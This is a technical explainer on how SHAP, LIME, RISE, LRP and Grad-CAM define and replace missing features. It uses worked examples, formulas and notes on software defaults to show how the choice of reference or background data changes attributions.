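# How SHAP, LIME, LRP, RISE and Grad-CAM define a missing feature

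## What it means to remove a feature from a model

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of machine-learning models. A model here is a trained function that takes a fixed-length list of numbers, called features, and returns an output such as a probability. The features might be the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a loan application. For a given input, the method gives each feature a score, called an attribution, that measures how much the feature contributed to the model's output. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and five of the best known are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping).

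Attribution methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (cited in Sarpong and Commey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see, including how a method defines an absent feature.

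### Blame needs a comparison

When an image classifier labels a brain scan "tumour", a doctor who asks which parts of the scan mattered is in effect asking what the classifier would have returned without them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference and to subtractive counterfactuals in psychology, in which one removes an event from a story and checks whether the ending changes. An attribution concerns what caused the model's output, and does not settle whether those parts of the scan have anything to do with the patient's illness.

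How much hangs on the comparison is easiest to see in a model simple enough for mental arithmetic. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose an investor puts 100,000 dollars into one investment and 1,000 into another, and a model predicts that the two will return 115,000. One possible attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. These gradients help the investor decide where to put the next dollar, but they don't show how much each investment contributed to the 115,000. To measure that, Ancona and colleagues compare the investor with one who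 put in nothing, which attributes 105,000 to the first investment and 10,000 to the second.

The ranking depends on which investor we compare with. If that investor put 99,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, instead of nothing into either, the first accounts for 1,050 and the second still for 10,000. This reverses the ranking, even though the model and the input are the same.

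A method's reference is whatever it compares the input with. It can be a single input, a distribution of inputs or a hidden state of the network. A baseline is a reference that is one concrete input, such as an all-black image or the investor with nothing. Both sets of scores above satisfy completeness, which means that they sum to the output at the input minus the output at the reference (115,000 minus 0 in the first case, 115,000 minus 103,950 in the second). Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages each feature's gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value. The resulting scores satisfy completeness for ordinary neural networks.

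It is less clear what makes a baseline good. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines a baseline as an input that carries no information and that the model scores near zero. An input can meet the second condition without meeting the first. If a classifier has only the labels "tumour" and "healthy" and its two probabilities sum to one, an image that scores near zero for "tumour" scores near one for "healthy", and it is hard to call that image uninformative. Papers also use the term differently. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) defines a baseline function as any rule that rewrites chosen features of an input, whether by inpainting them or by adding noise, which is much broader than a single black image.

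### Why nobody can simply leave the feature out

A trained model is a function $f$ of $d$ numbers and needs all $d$ of them to compute an output. The first layer of an image classifier, for example, computes weighted sums of the pixels. In the usual encoding, setting a pixel to 0 makes it black, which is a legitimate colour, so the pixel is still part of the input.

Covert and colleagues define a subset function $F(x, S)$, which returns an output for every input $x$ and every set $S$ of features to keep. A mask represents $S$ as a list of ones (keep) and zeros (remove). $F$ must not depend on the values of the features outside $S$. If $F$ also agrees with the model $f$ whenever $S$ contains every feature, they call it a subset extension of $f$.

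A model with 12 features has 4,096 possible masks, and the trained model fixes the value of $F$ only for the mask that keeps every feature. For the other 4,095, this definition allows any rule under which the removed values have no influence, so whoever explains the model has to choose the rule.

The cheapest rule is to write a fixed number or colour, the fill value, in place of each removed feature:

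$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the kept values and $r_{\bar S}$ for the values that fill the remaining slots. The fill values have to come from the same range as real data, so, as Ancona and colleagues point out, a placeholder for a missing feature is indistinguishable from a valid feature that happens to have that value. For example, much of a brain scan is already black, so blacking out a black corner removes nothing. Blacking out other regions can also mislead the model. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumour", but the prediction flips to "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, although the tumour is still in plain view. The altered scan is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the training data, and a systematic shift in predictions of this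 sort is called missingness bias.

Averaging over data avoids the commitment to one value. One draws values for the removed features from a sample of real inputs, runs the model on each combination and takes the mean output. There are two ways to draw. Marginal replacement ignores the features that remain:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Conditional replacement draws only values that fit them:

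$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Suppose a patient's record lists a weight of 20 kilograms and we remove the height. Marginal replacement draws heights from all patients, so in a mostly adult sample most draws pair an adult's height with a weight of 20 kilograms. Conditional replacement draws heights from patients who weigh about 20 kilograms, most of them children. In general, the two rules are equivalent only when the features are independent. Researchers still disagree about which rule to use, with Covert and colleagues arguing for the conditional rule and others for the marginal one.

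One can also retrain the model without the feature, which requires no invented values. A full set of masks needs one model per mask, so the number of models doubles with each added feature. Covert and colleagues did this for a census dataset with 12 features. A more serious problem is that retraining produces a different model. If a lender's model uses age and is retrained without it, the new model may rely on years in employment instead and return much the same output. The comparison then measures how much information age adds to the other columns, but reveals little about how the original model used age, which was the thing to explain.

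The remaining option is to hide random features while training the model, so that it learns to treat a zero as "missing". INVASE, a method for selecting the important features of an input, works this way. A variant leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the original's outputs from partial inputs. Both approaches require training data and computing time, and the first also requires control over the original model's training. Sridhar and colleagues note that someone who can reach a model only through a company's API cannot retrain it.

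Some popular methods don't completely remove a feature. When a region of a photograph is blurred, the new pixels still depend on the original ones, and Covert and colleagues observe that a large, smooth object such as a mountain remains after blurring.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and colleagues use subset functions to bring order to a large part of this literature. They define removal-based explanations as those that measure the impact of removing groups of features, and they show that three choices determine any such method:

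1. How the method removes features. This is the choice of $F$.
2. Which behaviour of the model it measures. Most methods measure the prediction itself, for example the probability of "tumour". Others measure the error against the true label, for one input or for a whole dataset. The result is a function $u(S)$ that gives one number for each set of kept features.
3. How it summarises $u$. There are $2^d$ values of $u(S)$, far too many to show anyone, so the method condenses them into one score per feature or into a short list of important features.

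"Explaining by Removing" counts 26 existing methods that fit its framework, including SHAP, LIME and RISE. The table below compares these three with four methods based on different choices. Occlusion blanks out one patch of an image at a time, a permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset, and leave-one-covariate-out retrains the model without one column. KernelSHAP is a practical implementation of SHAP.

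| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Average over data, conditional or marginal | Prediction | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP | Average over data, marginal | Prediction | Shapley value |
| LIME, images | Fill value chosen by the user, such as grey | Prediction | Coefficients of an additive model |
| LIME, tabular data | Random draws that depend on the original value | Prediction | Coefficients of an additive model |
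| RISE | Zeros | Prediction | Mean output when the feature is present |
| Occlusion | Zeros | Prediction | Effect of removing one feature |
| Permutation test | Average over data, marginal | Error over a dataset | Effect of removing one feature |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | Separate models | Error over a dataset | Effect of removing one feature |
| INVASE | Gaps during training | Expected error for one input | Small set of high-value features |

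SHAP, LIME and RISE all measure the prediction, so they can differ only in the first and last choices. LIME has two rows because it removes features differently for images and for tabular data. By the strict definition of a subset function, the tabular version does not fully remove a feature, because its random draws avoid the original value and so depend on it.

How a method summarises the effects of removing features can matter as much as how it removes them. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a shorter version of the same work, gives formulas that are easy to try on a small case. Suppose a tumour shows in two patches of a scan, the classifier returns 1 if either patch is visible and 0 if both are gone, and everyone accepts the removal rule. Then $u$ is 0 for the empty set of visible patches and 1 for the other three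 sets.

- Removing one patch at a time, as in occlusion, gives both patches a score of 0, since the other patch is always there to keep the output at 1.
- The Shapley value averages the change that a patch makes over every order in which the patches could arrive. A patch that arrives first raises the output by 1 and a patch that arrives second raises it by 0, so each scores one half.
- A linear model fitted to the four values of $u$ also gives each patch one half, if all four count equally and there is no penalty on large coefficients. (LIME in practice uses weights and usually a penalty.)
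- The mean output when a patch is present, RISE's summary, is 1 for both.

Occlusion's scores here are misleading, because the two patches together account for the whole prediction. The Shapley values satisfy completeness because they sum to 1, the difference between the output with all patches present and the output with none, whereas RISE's scores sum to 2. These differences come from how each method summarizes the model's outputs, not from what replaces a missing patch. So when SHAP and RISE disagree about a real image, one has to check whether the summary is responsible before attributing the disagreement to the fill value. The three choices are independent, so one can hold two fixed and vary the third, as Covert and colleagues did to build 68 new methods.

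### Methods that never alter the input

LRP and Grad-CAM are not among the 26 methods in the table, which feed altered inputs to the model (or, in a few cases, partial inputs to a substitute model) and record the outputs. These methods can work without access to the model's internals, but they take longer to run. Ancona and colleagues mention cases in which a perturbation method took hours on one image.

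LRP and Grad-CAM instead use quantities from inside the network as it processes the actual input. LRP starts from the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it according to how much each contributed to its signal. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter, or channel, produces a grid of outputs called an activation map. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to one layer's activation maps and uses it to weight each map in the final heatmap.

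LRP and Grad-CAM need only a forward pass and a backward pass. They never run the network on a blacked-out scan, so they avoid the flip to "healthy" that Sridhar and colleagues observed. However, an occlusion score is a change in output that anyone can check by running the model again, whereas Ancona and colleagues write that the scores of backward-pass methods "can hardly be directly related to a variation of the output."

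Methods that never run the model on a changed input can still depend on a reference. In the investment model, multiplying each gradient by the value of its feature gives 105,000 for the first investment and 10,000 for the second. This calculation uses only the actual input and the gradients there, but the scores are exactly those that come from comparing the input with an investor who has no money. Comparing it with an investor who has 99,000 in the first investment would require a different formula. Sarpong and Commey hold that every additive attribution method, meaning one whose scores divide up a single quantity, has an explicit or implicit reference. For LRP the implicit reference is zero signal. For Grad-CAM it is a hidden layer in which every activation is zero, rather than an image.

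## How SHAP averages over missing features

SHAP replaces a removed feature with values from real data and averages the model's outputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They adapted its calculation from cooperative game theory, using a method Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output.

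### The Shapley formula

As before, $u(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in $S$ to go on. With $d$ features in total, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out feature $i$. The square bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights that change by the share of all $d!$ orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features there are six orderings. Feature $i$ comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other features. The weights are therefore 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set containing one other feature, and 1/3 for the set containing both.

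When features are added one at a time, in any order, the changes in output add up to the output with all features minus the output with none. The same is true of the changes averaged over all orders, which is why Shapley values satisfy completeness. Exact computation is slow because each feature in a model with $d$ features needs $2^{d-1}$ differences, which is 2,048 for 12 features and more than 500 million for 30.

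The formula takes $u(S)$ as given. Lundberg and Lee define it by conditional replacement, as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. When $S$ is empty, $u(S)$ is the model's mean output over the data, and when $S$ contains every feature, it is $f(x)$. The SHAP values of a prediction therefore sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean output.

### From a conditional average to one average input

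Conditional distributions are hard to estimate, because few rows of a dataset (often none) match the kept values exactly. Lundberg and Lee therefore simplify the definition in stages. In the notation used here, with their equation numbers, the chain is

$$u(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \tag{9}$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \tag{10}$$

$$\approx \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \tag{11}$$

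$$\approx f(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]) \tag{12}$$

In equation 9, Lundberg and Lee choose a definition of a missing feature. They present the equation as an approximation to the model's output on a partial input, but most models have no such output to approximate. Equation 10 writes the same quantity as an average, with the kept values held fixed and the rest drawn from their distribution given those values.

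Equation 11 assumes that the removed features are independent of the kept ones, which turns conditional replacement into marginal replacement. For the patient who weighs 20 kilograms, this means treating height as unrelated to weight. Equation 12 also assumes that the model is linear, so the average of the outputs equals the output at the average input. A single row of column means can then replace the whole dataset as the reference. This row is a baseline, and each mask needs one run of the model instead of hundreds.

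*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a moving company whose model scores job applicants, returning 1 for men who are good lifters and 0 for everyone else. In the data, 90% of applicants are men, 50% are good lifters, and every good lifter is a man. Suppose an applicant is a man and a good lifter, and we keep the lifting feature but remove sex. Under equation 10, the missing value can only be "male" because all good lifters are men, so $u$ is 1. Under equation 11, 10% of draws are "female", so $u$ is 0.9. Equation 12 averages the missing feature before running the model, so the model receives a good lifter whose value for "male" is 0.9.

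| Removal rule | Output with both features removed | Score for "male" | Score for "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional average (equation 10) | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal average (equation 11) | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| One average applicant (equation 12) | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

The scores under equations 10 and 11 are from Merrick and Taly. Those under equation 12 assume that the model multiplies its two inputs. This matters because the average applicant has inputs of 0.9 for being male and 0.5 for lifting, which no real applicant has. If the model instead checks whether each input is at least 0.5, it returns 1 for the average applicant, as it does for the real one, and both scores drop to 0. The two versions of the model get different explanations even though they agree on every real applicant.

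### The missingness axiom and the uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee justify using Shapley values with a theorem. They consider explanations that are the sum of a starting value $\phi_0$ and one score for each feature marked as present, and they require these explanations to satisfy three properties.

- Local accuracy: for the input being explained, the sum equals the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature already marked as absent from that input gets a score of zero.
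- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall.

SHAP's missingness axiom requires a score of zero for any feature marked absent from the input. Suppose we explain a text classifier and mark each word of the vocabulary 1 if the document contains it and 0 if not. A word marked 0 adds nothing to the sum whatever its score, so local accuracy alone would allow it any score. For a loan application with every column filled in, all the marks are 1 and the axiom has no effect. The axiom does not define absence itself, so it does not specify what to feed the model when we delete a word that the document contains, which is the harder case.

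According to the theorem, the Shapley values are the only scores that have all three properties. Lundberg and Lee state it for a given removal rule, meaning a mapping from masks to model inputs. This restriction is essential because the three properties involve the model only through the $2^d$ numbers $u(S)$. Any removal rule produces such a list, and every list has exactly one set of Shapley values.

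All three rules in the hiring table pass the test, as does a fourth that draws every possible value with equal probability, regardless of the data. The fourth rule gives each feature 0.375, and it is the only one that gives equal credit to the two features, which the model treats identically. Merrick and Taly attribute the unequal scores under marginal replacement to the data, in which being male is more common than being a good lifter. The theorem is a good reason to use Shapley's averaging once someone has chosen a removal rule, but it gives no reason to prefer the conditional expectation over any other rule.

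The same limit applies to Lundberg and Lee's experiments with people. They asked 30 people to divide the credit for a patient's sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. The score was 5 for either symptom alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither. They also asked 52 people to divide a profit among three men. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through a network. But absence had an obvious meaning in these stories, such as a patient not having a cough. The results support Shapley's way of dividing credit but don't show what should replace a missing income or patch of pixels.

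### How KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP remove features

KernelSHAP works with any model. It draws a set of masks. For each mask it copies the kept values of the input into every row of a background dataset, runs the model on the resulting rows and averages the outputs, which is equation 11 with a finite sample. It then fits a linear model that predicts these averages from the masks. Lundberg and Lee prove that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values if the fit uses all masks, squared error, no penalty on the coefficients, and a weight for each mask known as the Shapley kernel:

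$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

With four features, a mask that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 1/4, and a mask that keeps two gets 1/8. The masks that keep all or none of them get infinite weight, which forces the scores to satisfy completeness. LIME fits the same kind of linear model but weights the masks differently.

The number of model runs is the number of masks times the number of background rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 1,024 masks and 100 rows on a credit dataset, or 102,400 altered inputs per explanation. They needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions.

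Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP by default selects ten features and scores only those, according to SHAP's documentation. In a model with 30 features, at least 20 scores are then exactly zero, and a zero may mean only that KernelSHAP did not select the feature.

TreeSHAP works on decision trees and ensembles of them. A tree tests one feature of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. SHAP's documentation lists two rules for removing features in TreeSHAP. The "interventional" rule is marginal replacement and needs a background dataset. The "tree_path_dependent" rule needs no background dataset because it uses the training example counts stored at the tree's branches. When a test uses a kept feature, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the input's value. When a test uses a removed feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by its share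 of the training examples.

The path-dependent rule is partly conditional and partly marginal. Suppose the moving company's model is a tree that splits on sex first and lifting second. If we remove the sex, 90% of the weight goes to the male branch, and $u$ is 0.9, the marginal answer. If we remove the lifting, the tree uses the share of good lifters among men, and $u$ is 0.56, the conditional answer. The scores are 0.078 for "male" and 0.422 for "good lifter", which match neither rule in the table above. A tree with the splits in the opposite order would return the same output for every applicant, but its scores would be 0 and 0.5.

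DeepSHAP is for neural networks and builds on DeepLIFT. It runs the network on the input and on a reference, then divides the change in each unit's output by the change in that unit's input to get the unit's multiplier. For example, a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero outputs 3 if it receives 3 for the input, and 0 if it receives −1 for the reference. Its output changes by 3 and its input by 4, so its multiplier is 3/4. DeepSHAP multiplies these multipliers backwards through the layers, as in the chain rule, and then multiplies each feature's result by that feature's difference from the reference.

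Lundberg and Lee's derivation uses the mean input as the reference, as in equation 12. The SHAP library instead uses each background sample in turn as the reference and averages the resulting scores, so that they sum to the prediction minus the mean output on the background, as SHAP's documentation explains. This brings DeepSHAP closer to marginal replacement, but it is still an approximation, because it never runs the network on a mixture of the input and a background sample and instead uses the multipliers to estimate what the network would have returned.

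### What the software does by default

The SHAP library's main interface takes a model and a "masker", the code that removes features. Users can write their own masker. SHAP's *Using a custom masker* shows a one-line example that sets removed features to zero, and the library computes Shapley values with it as it does with any other masker.

| Case | What replaces a removed feature |
|---|---|
| Table, with background data in place of a masker | Values from the background rows, at most 100 by default |
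| KernelSHAP | Values from the background dataset, which the user must supply |
| Trees, with background data | Values from the background dataset |
| Trees, without background data | Both branches, weighted by training counts |
| DeepSHAP | No replacement in the input: a comparison with each background sample |
| Images | No default: the user chooses a fill value, blurring or inpainting |

For tables, the standard masker averages over the background dataset and cuts it to 100 rows if it is larger, according to SHAP's documentation. Someone who passes 50,000 rows and keeps the default settings therefore gets a comparison with 100 of them. Version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, logs a message when the masker cuts the dataset, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Another masker for tables groups correlated features so that they tend to enter and leave together, and SHAP's *API Reference*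 lists one that infers removed values from the observed ones.

Since version 0.47, the default setting for trees has been "auto", which selects the interventional rule if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent rule otherwise. Two analysts who both keep this default can therefore compute different quantities for the same prediction of the same tree if only one of them supplies background data.

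Images are an exception, because SHAP usually produces one altered picture per mask instead of averaging over data. The image masker has no default fill. SHAP's documentation lists a user-supplied array, a blur and two inpainting algorithms as options, and its worked example for images uses inpainting, which fills a hole from the pixels around it. If the fill is a grey array, SHAP removes a patch just as LIME does with a grey fill, and the two methods differ only in how they summarise the outputs.

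With tabular data, SHAP's average can also reduce to a single reference value. KernelSHAP accepts a background dataset with one row, which SHAP's documentation suggests for large problems. If that row is all zeros, missing features are set to zero. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a neutral reference row is rare in tabular data, and that choosing between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

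### The background dataset sets the question

Under marginal replacement, a SHAP value is the mean of the Shapley values obtained by comparing the input with each background row separately. Merrick and Taly prove that this gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs over the rows first, because the Shapley formula only multiplies outputs by fixed weights and adds them. A SHAP explanation of a loan decision is therefore an average of comparisons between the applicant and the people in the background dataset, so whoever chooses the dataset decides who the applicant is compared with.

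A linear model shows the effect most plainly. If $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$, its SHAP value under independence is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$$

and the background enters only through the mean. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's constant term as the starting value $\phi_0$ here. The sum comes out right in general only if $\phi_0$ is the mean output.) If the average investor in the background put 99,000 dollars into the first investment and nothing into the second, the formula returns the 1,050 and 10,000 of the earlier example.

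Merrick and Taly tried two backgrounds on a model that predicts whether a borrower will default, trained on data from the lender Lending Club. They picked a high-income borrower whom the model scored at 0.28, too risky for a lender that accepts 15% of applications. They compared this borrower first with all applicants, then with only the accepted ones.

| Comparison group | Average prediction | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
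|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both lists. Debt, credit score and income appear irrelevant when the borrower is compared with all applicants, but together they make up almost a third of the total when the comparison is with accepted applicants. The model, borrower and prediction are the same in both rows, and only the question changes, from why the score is above average to why it is higher than the scores of people who got a loan.

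Merrick and Taly argue that a rejected borrower wants to be compared with accepted applicants, not with other rejected ones. They draw on psychological research which holds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and that what counts as normal depends on who is asking. A student who wonders why an essay got a B+ should see it compared with essays that got an A−, rather than with all the essays. On this view, the right reference depends on the question, and the person asking should choose it deliberately.

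Some backgrounds produce comparisons that nobody needs. Merrick and Taly explained a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars, drawing the value of each removed feature uniformly from its whole range. For one person, the method gave almost all the credit to capital gains, although that person had none, like more than 90% of the people in the data. A uniform draw almost never gives exactly zero, so the method had compared this person with a population in which practically everyone has capital gains.

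Even with a sensible background, averaging the comparisons can hide a feature's effect. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day got a mean score of 3, compared with 47 for the temperature, but the hour had the largest effect of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction when compared with some hours and lowered it when compared with others, so these effects nearly cancelled in the mean. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the comparisons as well as the mean. The spread can also be used to calculate a confidence interval. With 100 background rows, the 95% interval for the hour ran from −36 to 15, and with the full test set it narrowed to between 0 and 5.1.

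Background samples of 100 rows are common in practice. Using samples of this size, Hwang and colleagues explained a credit model's refusal of one applicant twice. The top-ranked features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the other. Redrawing the background may not have been the only cause, since the masks could also vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues report that Yuan et al. (2022) found more stable results with 1,000 rows than with 100. Summarising the data by a few cluster centres also reduces the variation, but Hwang and colleagues point out that this changes the reference, so the scores can settle far from those for the full dataset.

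*RelShap* (2026) reports that choosing between the training set and the full dataset as reference data has negligible impact when both follow the same distribution. This is compatible with Merrick and Taly's result, since accepted applicants differ systematically from applicants in general. *RelShap* also cites work by Laberge and colleagues in which a manipulated background substantially distorts SHAP explanations. A lender that selects its own background rows therefore has some control over which features appear to have caused a refusal.

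## How LIME replaces missing features

LIME alters an input many times, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. In one example, a classifier separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanation of one post highlights words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject.

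LIME defines and replaces absent features differently for images, text and tables, whereas KernelSHAP always takes the values of removed features from a background dataset.

### The algorithm

1. Choose interpretable features, meaning parts of the input that a person can recognise. For a text these are words. For an image they are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Each part is either present (1) or absent (0), so the original input is a list of ones.
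2. Draw random masks $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each of which marks some parts as absent.
3. Turn each mask $z_i$ into an altered input $x_i$ and run the model on it.
4. Give each altered input a weight $\pi_i$, which is larger the more closely the mask resembles the list of ones.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the masks, by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

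The score of part $j$ is $\beta_j$. Ribeiro and colleagues select a few parts and fit coefficients only for those, so that the explanation is short enough to read. The fit uses weights because a complicated model may be close to linear around one input even if it is far from linear elsewhere.

For images, the weight depends only on the fraction $t$ of superpixels that the mask removes. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derive it from the default settings as

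$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. An image with a quarter of its superpixels removed has a weight of 0.87. The weight falls to 0.50 with half of them removed, 0.14 with three quarters removed and 0.0003 with all of them removed.

These weights make the method look more local than it is. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly choose how many parts to keep, then which ones. The released code does something similar for text, but for images it keeps or removes each superpixel with equal probability. The images in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments had 60 superpixels on average, and at that number more than 95% of masks remove between 22 and 38. Apart from the original, which the code always includes, nearly all of the 1,000 images that LIME generates by default have about half their superpixels replaced. The attributions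 describe how the model behaves on such images, so the choice of replacement affects almost every model output used in the fit.

### Painting over image regions

In Ribeiro and colleagues' paper, a 0 in the mask means that a superpixel is "grayed out". The released code instead fills each removed superpixel with its own mean colour, unless the user supplies a colour. (According to a comment in the code, the default is the mean colour of the image, but the code computes the mean separately for each superpixel, as Garreau and Mardaoui also describe.) Two people who both report using LIME on a photograph may therefore have removed parts of it in different ways.

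By default, LIME fills a missing superpixel with its mean colour. If the superpixel is already a uniform colour, this changes nothing, so the model returns the same output whether the mask marks it present or absent. Its score should then be zero however much the model relies on it, although sampling noise and LIME's weights can move it slightly off zero. For example, if a tumour appears in a scan as an evenly bright patch that forms one superpixel, it stays visible in every altered scan and gets a score near zero, whereas a black fill would hide it.

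The segmentation algorithm groups similar pixels into superpixels, so the default fill is often close to what it replaces, even though real superpixels are rarely perfectly uniform. Garreau and Mardaoui note that an important superpixel could therefore score near zero. A fixed colour has this problem only in regions that already have that colour.

Other implementations have their own defaults. Euranova's *lime*, a module of the MUPPET library, masks image regions by setting them to zero.

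### Deleting words

By default, LIME's text explainer removes a word by deleting every occurrence of it from the document. For a classifier that only counts words, this is about as close to true absence as any method gets, because the word's count becomes zero, as it is in any document that lacks the word. The altered input therefore resembles an ordinary document, unless so many words are deleted that little text remains.

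Deletion is less neutral for a model that uses word order. Removing "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad", which has its own meaning. The user can instead have LIME treat each occurrence of a word separately and replace it with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". This preserves the positions of the other words, but the placeholder probably never appeared in the model's training data.

LIME scores only the words that the document contains. If a spam filter passes an email because the word "lottery" is missing from it, no LIME score will show that.

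### Resampling table columns

LIME can't delete or paint over a column of a table, so it first divides the column's values into bins. According to LIME's documentation, the default is to divide them at the quartiles, so each of the four bins holds about a quarter of the training data. For each altered row, the code randomly picks a bin for every column, with probability proportional to how common that bin is in the training data, and then draws a value from within it. It marks the column 1 if the new value is in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise.

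For tabular data, LIME counts a feature as absent when its new value falls in a different bin from the original. A feature that counts as present can also have a new value, because the code redraws values within the original bin too. With four equal bins, a feature is present in about a quarter of the altered rows. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the explanation therefore shows the importance of the feature lying in a particular range, say between 1.5 and 7.8, rather than the importance of the feature itself.

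LIME also draws each column separately, so it can combine a tall person's height with a child's shoe size. When KernelSHAP removes a patient's height and shoe size, it copies both replacement values from the same background patient, so they are at least consistent with each other.

The bins can distort even a very simple explanation. Suppose a model adds one point to an applicant's score for each thousand dollars of income. The quartiles of income are 30, 50 and 80 thousand dollars, and incomes in the four bins average 20, 40, 60 and 120 thousand, so the overall mean is 60 thousand. With many samples, LIME's score for income is the average of the applicant's own bin minus the average of the other three. Under marginal replacement, SHAP's score is the applicant's income minus the overall mean.

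| Income (thousands) | LIME score | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | −26.7 | −11 |
| 51 | 0 | −9 |
| 79 | 0 | 19 |
| 81 | 80 | 21 |

The applicants with incomes of 51 and 79 thousand dollars get the same LIME score because they are in the same bin. That score is zero because their bin happens to have the same average as the other three bins combined. A reader would conclude that income played no part, even though each thousand dollars added a point. The applicants with 79 and 81 thousand are almost identical but get scores of 0 and 80.

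If users turn off binning, LIME draws numerical values from a normal distribution with the column's mean and standard deviation, and fits the linear model directly to those values. The coefficients are then slopes, so they are closer to the investment model's gradients than to a comparison with an applicant who lacks the feature.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME's masks are random, so two runs on the same input give different scores. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the scores converge as the number of masks $n$ grows, provided the model's output is bounded. Their proof leaves out the penalty on large coefficients that the released code adds. The number of masks the theorem requires grows with $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ is the kernel width. With 60 superpixels and the default kernel width, this factor exceeds $10^{40}$, so the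 theorem doesn't guarantee that 1,000 masks bring the scores close to their limit. Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments are better evidence that they do, since LIME's scores with 1,000 masks matched their formulas on simple models.

The limit is easiest to read when the kernel is so wide that all masks have the same weight. It is then

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 0]$$

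which is the model's mean output over the altered images that show superpixel $j$, minus its mean output over those that hide it. The fill value enters through $x$, since every altered image has fill in about half of its superpixels.

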